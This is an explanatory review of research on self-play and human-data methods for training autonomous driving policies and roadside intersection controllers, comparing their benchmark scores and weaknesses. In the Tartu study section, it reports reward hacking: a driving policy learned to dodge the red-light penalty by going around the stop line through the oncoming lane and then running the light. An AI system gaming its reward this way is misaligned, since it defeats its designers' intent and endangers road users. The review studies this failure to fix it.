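*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt at the University of Tartu, in Estonia, to build a similar system that could eventually drive in the city. Using the open-source simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes, the researchers trained two networks for eight to ten days on one GPU each. The first, Deep Sets, resembles Gigaflow's design with a short-term memory added. The second is a Transformer, which can relate every nearby object to every other. The scores below are for the CARLA Leaderboard routes.

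| | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Share of route completed | 56% | 84% | 97% |
| Infraction factor | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Training experience | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| Parameters | 596,000 | 638,000 | 6 million |

CARLA's driving score is the share of the route completed times an infraction factor, which starts at 1. Each red light violation multiplies the factor by 0.7 and each stop sign violation by 0.8, so a car that runs two red lights and a stop sign keeps 39% of its score even if it hits no one. With Gigaflow's infraction factor, the Transformer would have scored about 80. Its rate of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to Gigaflow's, so most of its shortfall comes from breaking traffic rules.

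**Stop signs.** The researchers watched recordings of 117 stop sign violations. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was at the junction or the car had no need to interact with one. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. Much of this happened because the researchers did not penalise cars in training for crossing the line without stopping. They made that choice because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu.

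Of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer, about 84% happened when the light changed after the car crossed the stop line, which the training environment allows and CARLA does not. The other 16% were reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. Each red light's stop line spans only the lane entering the junction, and only cars that cross the line are penalized. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane and then running the red light.

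In 63 constructed encounters in Tartu, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would have collided if neither had changed speed. They never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters, even though the stop line required the side-road car to yield. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the order in only one encounter. The cars settled who went first without using the law, which works among copies of the same policy but could be dangerous with a human on the main road who expects priority.

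Sisask and colleagues also conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In 11% of the Waymax failures they reviewed, the car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake as another car approached. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved again. CARLA's scripted drivers do not back up to make room, and a policy trained only with copies of itself may never have needed other drivers to do so. Gigaflow's blind and erratically braking drivers plausibly guard against relying on cooperation, and the Tartu researchers do not describe using any such drivers in their training.

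### What explains the gap

Lack of experience probably explains many of the failures of skill, such as clipping the road edge or stopping halfway through a tight turn. The Transformer had driven for 57 years, about as much as the Gigaflow policy had when it was just starting to merge. The Deep Sets network had driven for 630 years, an amount between those at which the Gigaflow policy was unreliable and reliable. The comparison is rough because the networks and simulators differ. The Transformer also completed far more of its routes than Deep Sets did, with less than a tenth of the experience.

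The effect of network size is harder to judge. The Tartu networks have a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters, or about a fifth excluding Gigaflow's critic. Larger networks made little difference in the researchers' preliminary runs, but they may need far more experience before their advantage appears.

The rule-breaking comes mostly from the reward, and more training would not necessarily fix it, because a policy that gains by driving around a stop line should get better at it with practice. Relative to the reward for a waypoint, the Tartu penalties for crashes and red lights were at least as large as Gigaflow's, so the conditions that trigger the penalties are a more likely cause than their size. It is unclear whether Gigaflow penalized running stop signs, because the main text lists such a penalty but the formula in the appendix covers only red lights. The policy committed almost no stop sign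 violations in CARLA, which suggests that something in its training discouraged them. It is also unknown why the policy hardly ever went around red lights, since Gigaflow's lights and penalties seem to work much like Tartu's.

The maps may also have contributed, because Gigaflow trained on altered versions of CARLA's towns, while the Tartu policies had not trained on any CARLA town. All these factors differed at once, so the study cannot show how much of the gap each one caused.

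Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, which would close the loophole. Yielding is harder to reward, because they have not found a general algorithm that determines whether a car gave way at a line. Randomising the collision weight did work as intended. Near the end of training, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% of random pairs.

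### Is self-play needed?

Self-play makes every vehicle a learner, which takes a lot of computation, and one large comparison found little benefit. In *DriveZero*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Xiaomi trained a driving policy with PPO in simulated worlds that start from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. Only one car in each world learns. The others replay the recording, follow the Intelligent Driver Model or occasionally brake hard. Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, or roughly 2,000 GPU-hours, close to Gigaflow's 1,900. The policy scored 94.25 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8.

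The researchers then let the same policy also control up to ten of the surrounding vehicles. Averaged over six nuPlan tests, the single-car version scored 93.01, and four self-play versions scored between 92.24 and 93.11. The best self-play version also trained for twice as many updates, though with a quarter as many worlds, so its lead of 0.1 can't be attributed to self-play.

Extra computation during the drive helped more. In one variant, the car samples up to 64 actions at each decision, simulates each for one second and switches only if one looks clearly better than its usual choice. This raised the average to 93.57. The gain averaged about one point when the other vehicles replayed their recordings, but only about 0.1 when they reacted to the car. The search assumes that the other vehicles continue their current motion, which may explain the difference.

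*DriveZero* attributes self-play's poor results to the benchmark, which surrounds the tested vehicle with Intelligent Driver Model cars and does not reward more natural interaction. This is plausible, because the single-car version is trained and tested among the same kind of driver. In Yan and Liu's ramp-merging experiments, by contrast, training the cars together worked better. Nobody has yet run the decisive test of both kinds of policy among drivers that neither met in training.

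nuPlan can also reward the wrong behaviour. When the Xiaomi researchers added a penalty for running red lights, violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03% of scenes, yet all six scores dropped, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan does not count red lights, so a car that stops for them only loses progress.

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, from the company Applied Intuition, argue that copies of one policy can settle into symmetric habits that fail with other road users. They kept self-play but took road layouts from real maps and added scripted road users and hazards: cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, cars run by a conventional planner, crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers. Their policy scored 94.19 on the nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow. On InterPlan, which rewrites nuPlan scenes into rare situations such as accident sites and lane changes in dense traffic, it scored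 70.87, against 63.66 for the best earlier planner.

Wu and colleagues credit the scripted hazards for the InterPlan result, but they report no run without those hazards. In another of their experiments, policies trained on five CARLA towns did nearly as well in real cities as policies trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes, which suggests that real maps matter less than one might expect. This weakens the case that Tartu's single map held its policies back, although they did not test the reverse, moving policies from a real city into CARLA.

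Gigaflow also assumes that the car already knows where everything is. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) address this by training a Gigaflow-style policy and then teaching a second network to imitate it from simple rendered images. The second network drives every car during this imitation stage. After they adapted its vision to real camera images, it scored 38.5 in a photorealistic simulator, against 38.1 for the best comparable planner trained on human driving.

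Neither Gigaflow nor TerraZero has driven a real car. Xiaomi has put its policy on a small fleet, choosing the self-play version, reasoning that scripted traffic does not respond as real drivers do. The evidence so far is a demonstration video of the car driving itself along a crowded city road, with no count of kilometres or safety-driver interventions.

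## Adding human data to self-play

Self-play trains a policy to work with copies of itself, and several conventions can work equally well among copies. In the two-car game from the first section, "A goes first" and "B goes first" are both equilibria. Suppose one population of cars learns in simulation that the car on the right goes first, and another, trained separately, learns that the car on the left does. Within either population, one car waits for 2 seconds and the other loses nothing, so the average loss is 1 per car. When a right-first car meets a left-first car at a junction, both go if the right-first car is on the right, and each loses 100. If it is on the left, both wait and each loses 4. The average loss over these two cases is 52 per car, although training succeeded in both populations.

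Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, call two conventions incompatible when each is an equilibrium but a mixture of them is not. They trained ten simulated cars on a small grid, where a car earned a reward of 1 for each goal it reached and lost 5 for hitting another car. The cars learned to keep left in some of the 20 training runs and right in the others, and a car placed in a group with the opposite habit earned less reward.

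Lerer and Peysakhovich then added 20 recorded decisions, two for each car, from the group the car was going to join. These were enough for self-play to settle on that group's side of the road, though far too few to teach driving by imitation alone. Self-play taught the cars to drive, so the recordings only had to make the training favour one convention.

Larger driving simulations show a similar weakness. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them in 1,000 busy scenes. The policies caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of themselves. They caused about ten times as many among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, and this rate did not fall steadily with more training. Part of the gap may arise because the model's cars do not brake for crossing traffic. Distelzweig and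 colleagues credit Gigaflow's randomised rewards with narrowing the gap, but say this takes a very large amount of training.

### The penalty for departing from human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, apply the idea of adding a few recordings to realistic traffic. Their method has two stages:

1. They train a network, the anchor, to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, made up of 200 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They use only the car that carried the sensors, because its path is the most accurate in each recording. Then they freeze the anchor.
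2. They train a new policy from scratch by self-play, with copies controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and penalise it for departing from the anchor.

The reward is deliberately bare. A road user earns 1 for reaching its destination, loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and otherwise gets nothing. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\, \log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right].$$

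The first term is the PPO objective with its sign reversed, so lowering it raises the reward. In the second term, $\tau(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor takes action $a$ after observing $o$, and $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the policy's probability of taking the same action. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

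Suppose the anchor yields 90% of the time at a junction. A policy that yields half the time has a divergence of 0.37, one that yields 10% of the time has 1.76, and one that yields 1% of the time has 3.82. The penalty rises steeply as the policy gets closer to ruling out what people usually do. It applies in every situation the policy reaches during self-play, including many that are missing from the anchor's training data, where the anchor may predict human behaviour poorly.

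The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between earning reward and resembling the anchor. At zero, the method is ordinary self-play. At a very high weight, the policy would copy the anchor, which completed only 37% of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Cornelisse and colleagues use 0.075.

The method grew out of human-regularised PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) described in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They also used 30 minutes of recordings, with a penalty weight of 0.06, but their simulator was slow, and five days of training produced only 140 million steps. On the training scenes, cars trained with ordinary self-play had a collision rate of 4.0% among copies of themselves and 24.2% among recorded drivers. With the penalty, the rates were 3.0% and 10.1%. Higher weights brought the driving closer to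 the recordings, but the cars also left the road more often.

### Thirty minutes of driving, fifteen hours of training

The newer simulator is much faster. Training ran for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer GPU. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. In the main test, the policy drives one car while every other road user replays its recorded path. A collision counts as the policy's fault if its car was moving towards a road user in front of it. SMART, the comparison in the last row, is a traffic model trained by imitation on the whole Waymo training set.

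| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | Collisions in recorded traffic | At-fault collisions in recorded traffic | Left the road | Scenes completed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
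| 52 days (SMART) | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought little further improvement. The remaining crashes were also milder. Without human data, about 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply. With human data, about one of the 62 did.

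The overall improvement is smaller than these figures suggest. With 30 minutes of data, the share of scenes completed cleanly hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often. Other road users also hit the car in about 1.3% of scenes, up from 0.6%, calculated by subtracting at-fault collisions from all collisions. The car drove more slowly and left larger gaps, which may be why recorded traffic ran into it more often.

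Speed may explain much of the difference between the policies. Cars trained without human data finished their scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, and cars trained with it took 6.4 seconds. The discount factor is 0.99 for each tenth of a second, so reaching the destination is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4 seconds. The bare reward therefore favors hurrying, which the penalty counteracts. The results don't show how much of the difference comes from learning when people yield and how much from learning how fast they drive. Cornelisse and colleagues also didn't test whether human data would help a policy that already had Gigaflow's richer rewards and deliberately faulty drivers.

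The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the human input. Training used the road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes (125 hours of traffic), and each destination was where the real road user ended up. With only 10 such scenes, at-fault collisions rose to 14%, even with the 30-minute anchor. Recording this information still takes work, though less than recording good demonstrations.

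### Recorded drivers do not react

Suppose that, in a recording, an oncoming driver slowed to let the original car turn left, then sped up again. If the policy turns a second later than the original driver, the replayed car may hit it, whereas a real driver would probably have kept braking. The test can therefore count a reasonable manoeuvre as a failure, and it favours policies that reproduce human drivers' timing.

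Testing against recorded traffic also hides mutual yielding. The other car leaves when it left in the recording, however long the policy waits, so a standoff always ends. A policy that yields too readily can therefore pass the test if it reaches its destination in time, even though two cars using it could both stay stopped on a real road.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against recorded traffic. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes when driving among recorded vehicles, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when driving among copies of themselves. A low collision rate in recorded traffic can therefore come partly from learning how the recorded vehicles behave.

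Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledged in 2024 that replayed drivers do not react, and suggested testing with reactive simulated cars or with people in virtual reality. The 2026 study includes tests with reactive cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The table shows results for the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions, recorded traffic | At-fault collisions, reactive traffic | Completed cleanly, reactive traffic |
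|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% | 90.8% |

The benefit is smaller when the other cars react. The reported standard errors for the collision rates are about 0.4 percentage points, but they appear to be calculated as if ten runs of each scene were independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. No human has yet driven alongside these policies, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is unclear how well the results transfer to real roads.

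### SPACeR: a large traffic model as the reference

The anchor in these studies is a small network that imitates individual drivers. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger anchor, a version of SMART with about 3.2 million parameters, pretrained on recorded traffic and then refined in closed-loop simulation. This anchor takes the whole scene as input, while the self-play policy has 65,000 parameters and gets information only about its surroundings. The method is mainly meant to produce realistic traffic for testing other planners.

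During training, each action earns an extra reward proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the reference gives it, and a KL penalty keeps the policy's probabilities close to the reference's. The extra reward alone makes driving more uniform. If 60% of human drivers go at some junction and 40% wait, going earns a larger extra reward than waiting, so the policy learns to go every time. The KL penalty is zero only when the policy also splits 60 to 40. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty accounted for most of the gain in realism.

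SPACeR's KL term also compares the probabilities in the opposite direction from Cornelisse and colleagues'. Suppose the reference yields 90% of the time and the policy always yields. The divergence is 0.11 in SPACeR's version and infinite in Cornelisse and colleagues', because the policy never takes an action that people sometimes take. SPACeR's version therefore lets a policy settle on the most common human choice, if the reward favours it.

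The Waymo Sim Agents benchmark scores realism by how likely the recorded movements are under the simulated traffic. The table also includes a self-play policy that Wu and colleagues trained without human driving data and compared with SPACeR on this benchmark.

| Method | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
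| Human-regularised PPO | 0.716 | 0.668 | 4.4% |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
| SMART, further trained in simulation | 0.766 | not reported | 6% |

SPACeR simulates about 212 scenes a second on one GPU, compared with 22.5 for SMART. It needs a reference model trained on far more data than Cornelisse and colleagues used, but that model can be fairly weak. When Chang and colleagues used one with 0.3 million parameters that scored only 0.636 for realism, SPACeR still reached 0.732. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues' realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of recordings and did not improve with more. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable because their ordinary self-play baselines differ.

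The realism score has the same bias as replayed traffic. In one scene, SPACeR's car legally drove straight on but received a low score because the recorded car had turned into a car park. Policies can also score higher by reproducing sensor errors that make recorded cars appear to collide.

### Does human data hold the policy back?

Wu and colleagues argue that penalising departures from human driving keeps a policy close to the recordings, while self-play could explore beyond them. Their results partly support this. Their policy, trained without human driving data, nearly matches SPACeR's realism for vehicles with a sixth of its collisions, but it does worse for pedestrians and cyclists. *DriveZero* gives further support. Its camera-based planner learned from a reinforcement-trained policy instead of human paths and scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, compared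 with 94.8 for the human drivers. NAVSIM does not measure whether nearby drivers could anticipate what the car would do.

These policies can outperform the drivers or networks they imitate. Cornelisse and colleagues' policy completed 97% of scenes cleanly, while its anchor completed 37%. In the 2024 study, replaying the recorded drivers' actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, probably in part because of errors in reconstructing those actions. The trained policy left the road in 2 to 4% of cases. But the penalty discourages departures from faults as much as departures from conventions, which probably explains why cars left the road more often as Cornelisse and Vinitsky raised its weight.

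A possible compromise is to use human data early in training and then withdraw them. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a permanent penalty for departing from the data can create equilibria that the original game lacks. Suppose five players each score a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If a rule forces one of them always to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Without the rule, the player choosing A would switch to B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing the penalty's weight to zero during training, although a fixed weight caused no trouble in their own games.

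Cornelisse and colleagues keep the weight fixed. If they removed it late in training, the policy might keep a convention about who goes first, since a car that breaks it while others follow it risks a collision. The policy would probably not keep driving at human speed, because the remaining reward is higher for arriving sooner.

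## A roadside controller pretrained on recorded traffic and fine-tuned in simulation

The policies in the last two sections run on the car, and each car has to predict what the others will do. Alternatively, a computer at the junction can tell every connected vehicle when to cross. Dresner and Stone proposed a scheme of this kind in 2008. As *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes it, an approaching car sends an "intersection manager" a request to reserve the space and time it needs. The manager simulates the car's path and checks it against confirmed reservations. If nothing conflicts, the car gets its slot and tries to keep to it. Otherwise, it may send another request later.

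Suppose car A has reserved the middle of the junction from 4.0 to 4.6 seconds from now, and car B, on the crossing road, requests it from 4.3 to 4.9. The manager rejects the request. B slows slightly and requests 4.7 to 5.3, which the manager accepts. Even if both cars arrive at the same time, the manager processes one request before the other, so the cars never have to agree on which goes first.

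In Dresner and Stone's simulations of balanced traffic with only autonomous cars, delays were far shorter than with traffic lights. According to *LIDSA* (2026), later researchers extended the scheme with learned rules, slot assignment with formal safety guarantees, and negotiation between cars. Most of this work used only simulation. In one of the few physical demonstrations, described in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (2026), a central controller schedules one-tenth-scale cars so that they cross without stopping. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (Klimke, Mertens and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two planners in real mixed traffic, one of them trained by reinforcement learning. The roadside computer sends each connected car only a time window, and the car plans its own movement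 to fit that window.

*Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the roadside unit drive the cars. The unit is a computer with a laser scanner that maintains a live virtual copy of the junction, known as a digital twin. It can detect a cyclist hidden from an approaching car by a building. Ten times a second, it assembles an observation for each connected car, which includes the car's own speed, position and heading, the relative positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the distance and direction of pedestrians, and whether the car is turning left, turning right or going straight. A neural network converts this into an acceleration and a steering rate, which the unit sends to the car by radio.

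The system controls one to three cars at a time. In a follow-up, *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated six connected cars and tested the system with a real one. Standoffs between connected cars should be rare because a single controller decides which goes first. But it can't control human drivers, so it still has to learn how to deal with them.

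### Stage one: learning from recordings

Training starts with offline reinforcement learning on inD, a set of drone recordings of traffic at German intersections. The recordings show where each car went but not how its driver used the pedals and steering wheel, so Yu and colleagues estimate the actions from successive positions. They train separate networks for left turns, right turns and straight crossings.

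Each network has an actor and a critic, as in the earlier systems, but this critic estimates $Q(o,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ after observing $o$. It learns partly from its own later estimates. When a recorded step earned reward $r$ and led to observation $o'$, training moves $Q(o,a)$ towards

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(o', \pi(o')),\ Q_2(o', \pi(o'))\big),$$

where $\pi(o')$ is the action that the current policy would take next.

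The action $\pi(o')$ may be one that no recorded driver took, so the critic's estimate of its value is a guess. Training the actor to maximize this estimate pushes it towards actions whose values are overestimated. In a simulator, the car would try the action, perhaps crash, and the outcome would correct the estimate. Recordings can't provide this correction, and the error spreads to earlier steps through the targets. Using the lower of two critics' estimates reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because both critics can overestimate the same action.

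Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the critic's training that marks down actions missing from the data:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(o,a')} - Q(o, a_{\text{data}})\right].$$

The sum runs over a sample of actions, some random and some from the current policy, and its logarithm is close to the highest estimate among them. $Q(o, a_{\text{data}})$ is the estimate for the action the driver took. The penalty is therefore large when the critic's estimate for some other action is well above its estimate for the recorded one.

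Suppose that every recorded driver in some situation yielded to a car 20 metres away. The critic estimates the value of yielding at 5, creeping forward at 4 and going at 8, although it has no data on going. The penalty, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is 3.07. If training lowers the estimate for going to 3, the penalty falls to 0.41 and the policy favours yielding, even though the data need not include a crash. The drawback is that the penalty treats dangerous and merely unusual actions alike.

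The actor then minimises

$$-\min_{j} Q_j(o, \pi(o)) + \lambda\, \lVert \pi(o) - a \rVert^2.$$

The first term favours actions with high estimates from the critic. The second, behaviour cloning, penalises the policy for departing from the recorded action $a$. Because the penalty is squared, it pulls the policy towards the average of what drivers did, which may be an action that no driver would take, as with the averaged accelerations in the model of Lian and colleagues. Training left and right turns separately prevents the network from averaging the two, but within each group it can still average going and yielding, and only the critic's term favours one over the other.

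The resulting policy reached about 112% of the reward of average driving in the recordings. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they scored a policy that had not yet driven. If the score came from the critic's own estimates, it is much weaker evidence than a closed-loop test.

### Stage two: fine-tuning in CARLA

Recorded cars don't react to the policy, so it is then fine-tuned online in the CARLA simulator, at a junction without signals. CARLA's built-in traffic software drives the other cars, and pedestrians walk through the scene. The algorithm is multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), one of the methods Chen and colleagues compared on ramps. It applies the PPO update to the left, straight and right networks, and a single shared critic evaluates all three. The actors and the critic gain self-attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each part of the scene in a decision.

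In the follow-up, Yu and colleagues give the weights in their reward. The system earns 100 when every connected car has reached its destination and 0.5 for each unit of progress along the route. It loses 50 for a collision and smaller amounts for abrupt control and for pairs of vehicles that are close to colliding. Because the 100 depends on all the connected cars arriving, the system gains if one car lets another go first and this gets them all across sooner. Like the ramp policy of Chen and colleagues, it gets no direct reward for sparing a human driver a delay.

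Discounting the reward by a factor of 0.99 per step also penalizes waiting. If the follow-up's controller also makes ten decisions a second, a five-second wait reduces the discounted value of the 100 reward to about 60. That loss of 40 is not far below the penalty of 50 for a collision, although a collision presumably forfeits the 100 as well.

The follow-up's second stage carries over only the policy's pretrained weights. It drops both the conservative critic and the imitation penalty, so nothing keeps the policy close to the recordings. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggested withdrawing human data gradually, but the follow-up withdraws it all at once. Training stops an update early if the policy has changed too much, but in the first phase this limit is five times looser than the base setting, so human habits are probably easiest to lose then.

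Traffic keeps right in Germany and left in Japan, so a left turn crosses oncoming traffic in the German recordings but not at the Japanese junctions. Unless Yu and colleagues mirrored the recordings, which they don't mention doing, they pretrained the left-turn network on turns that cross oncoming traffic and the right-turn network on turns that don't, the reverse of the situation in Japan. They acknowledge that the German data may introduce bias and rely on fine-tuning under Japanese traffic rules to correct it.

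### Does pretraining improve the final policy?

The table shows roughly how many simulated episodes each version needed before its performance levelled off. The version trained on mixed recordings comes from the follow-up.

| Version | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Full system | 250 |
| Pretrained, without self-attention or separate roles | 500 |
| Pretrained on all manoeuvres mixed together | 600 |
| No pretraining | over 800 |

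These figures show that pretraining speeds up learning, but not that it produces a better driver in the end. Yu and colleagues say that the full system outperformed the others throughout training, and they credit pretraining with a better start and faster learning, but they report test failure rates only for the full system. In the follow-up, they report lower final performance for the version trained on mixed recordings and for MADDPG, an older algorithm, but not for the version without pretraining, which may eventually catch up.

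The time saved is also small. A completed crossing takes about 5.5 seconds. If training episodes are about that long, 800 of them are 73 minutes of simulated traffic and 250 are 23 minutes. Gigaflow simulated over 900 years of driving per day, though CARLA is much slower. Pretraining would be worth far more if the fine-tuning were done on real cars, where each early mistake could injure someone.

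Such fast learning also suggests that the task is narrow, since Gigaflow's policy needed decades of simulated driving before it began to merge.

The follow-up repeats the figures of 250, 500 and 800 episodes and the score of 112%, although it describes a different training junction and a different set of reward terms. The results may therefore come from the same training runs, in which case they do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

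### Testing the failure rate

Yu and colleagues then ran 10,000 test episodes and counted each one that ended in a collision or a timeout as a failure. For comparison, they used Autoware Universe, an open-source, rule-based driving system, to control a single car. The counts and 95% intervals in the table are calculated assuming 10,000 episodes per row.

| Test | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval | Average time |
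|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003 to 0.06% | 5.52 s |
| Two cars | 3 | 0.03% | 0.006 to 0.09% | 5.49 s |
| Three cars | 2 | 0.02% | 0.002 to 0.07% | 5.25 s |
| Three cars, new junction | 2 | 0.02% | 0.002 to 0.07% | 5.15 s |
| Autoware, one car | 531 | 5.31% | 4.9 to 5.8% | 5.77 s |

The gap between the learned system and Autoware is far too large to be chance. The differences between one, two and three cars could easily be chance, so the test cannot show whether coordinating more cars is harder. Even a failure rate of 0.02% would mean two failures a day at a junction that 10,000 cars cross daily, and the upper end of the interval would mean seven.

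The failure count combines collisions and timeouts, so a rule-based car that waits for a safe gap until time runs out counts the same as one that drives into another vehicle. The distinction matters most for Autoware, and many of the 531 failures may be standstills. In the follow-up's simulations, Yu and colleagues saw Autoware cars repeatedly yield to each other near the points where their paths crossed.

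Autoware was also at a disadvantage because it is a general driving system not trained for this junction, whereas the learned policy was trained there among the same simulated drivers. The policy could also use the roadside unit's view of the whole junction, while Autoware presumably had only the car's sensors. The test doesn't show how much each advantage contributed to the improvement. Running Autoware with the roadside view would have helped, as would reporting failure rates for the versions without pretraining or attention.

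The new-junction test partly addresses this concern. The researchers moved the three-car policy, without further training, to a simulated map of a junction on their campus in Tokyo. The failure rate did not change, so the policy can handle a different road layout. CARLA's software presumably still drove the other cars, so the test gives little evidence about how the policy would handle unfamiliar drivers. The learned policy that Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues tested failed only when it met such drivers.

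These rates also cannot be meaningfully compared with those of reservation schemes, because researchers use different tests. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, called for an agreed evaluation scenario.

### Denser traffic at three Japanese junctions

The follow-up uses harder simulations. Yu and colleagues rebuilt three real sites in Japan, chosen using accident statistics: an unsignalised ramp merge, an unsignalised T-junction, and a signalised intersection where three lanes narrow to two. Each simulation kept 20 vehicles on the road, six of them connected, and delayed the roadside unit's control by 50 ms to imitate computation and radio delays.

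When six of 20 vehicles are connected, both vehicles in a random pair are connected only 8% of the time, and exactly one is connected 44% of the time. Most of a connected car's encounters are therefore with simulated human drivers, whom the roadside unit can predict but not direct.

Over 2,000 crossings, the roadside system had shorter travel times and a lower rate of conflicts than either Autoware running separately in each connected car or CARLA's own rule-based controller, and its cars needed gentler braking to avoid a crash. The researchers attribute Autoware's delays to each car deciding independently from what it could see. The roadside system introduces a shared view and shared control together, so the simulations don't separate their effects.

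### Computing time

On a desktop graphics card, the policy took an average of 23.7 ms for one car, 31.4 ms for two and 38.2 ms for three. The longest computation in any test was 42.6 ms, within the 100 ms available for each decision. Each extra car added about 7 ms. At that rate, 11 cars would take about 96 ms, leaving almost no time for sensing and radio. Computation time still grows much more slowly with the number of cars than it did in the exhaustive game searches on the scale-model cars, though those cars needed no radio link.

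### One real car and one virtual car

Yu and colleagues then installed a roadside unit on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo. They drove a small electric car through the junction with a second car that existed only in the digital twin. The unit controlled both cars in the same way. They used a virtual second car because two real ones would have been costly and risky on a campus crowded with pedestrians.

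In the baseline, the roadside unit still detected pedestrians in the blind spot and told the car about them, but the car planned its own response with Autoware. This comparison is fairer than the earlier one because both versions had the same information about the blind spot. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| | Car plans for itself | Roadside unit in control |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a decision | 74 ms | 42 ms |
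| Distance from pedestrian when stopped | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Total time to cross | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

Faster decisions can't explain the larger distance from the pedestrian. At 5 m/s, a car travels 16 cm in the 32 ms saved, but the distances differ by 5.3 m. The two controllers evidently planned to stop in different places, and engineers can usually adjust how far from a pedestrian a rule-based planner stops. Hardware may account for some of the 32 ms, since the baseline ran on the car's laptop and the learned policy ran on a faster roadside computer.

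The 42 ms is also only part of the delay. Sensing adds about 29 ms, one-way radio transmission adds 8.5 ms, and the car takes about 100 ms to respond physically to a command. The total is about 180 ms, during which a car at 5 m/s covers 0.9 metres.

The trial shows that the full chain from roadside scanner to moving car works on real equipment. It is much weaker evidence of how well the system decides who goes first, because a virtual car can't collide with a real one or hesitate as a human driver does.

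### If the radio link fails

A lost connection matters more when the roadside unit makes more of the decisions. A car that has received a time window can still drive itself through the junction if the connection drops, but a car controlled by Yu and colleagues' system receives only its next acceleration and steering commands. Autoware drives the car until it is within 25 metres of the roadside unit and has completed the handover, and takes over again once the car leaves. Yu and colleagues don't describe what happens if the connection drops halfway across.

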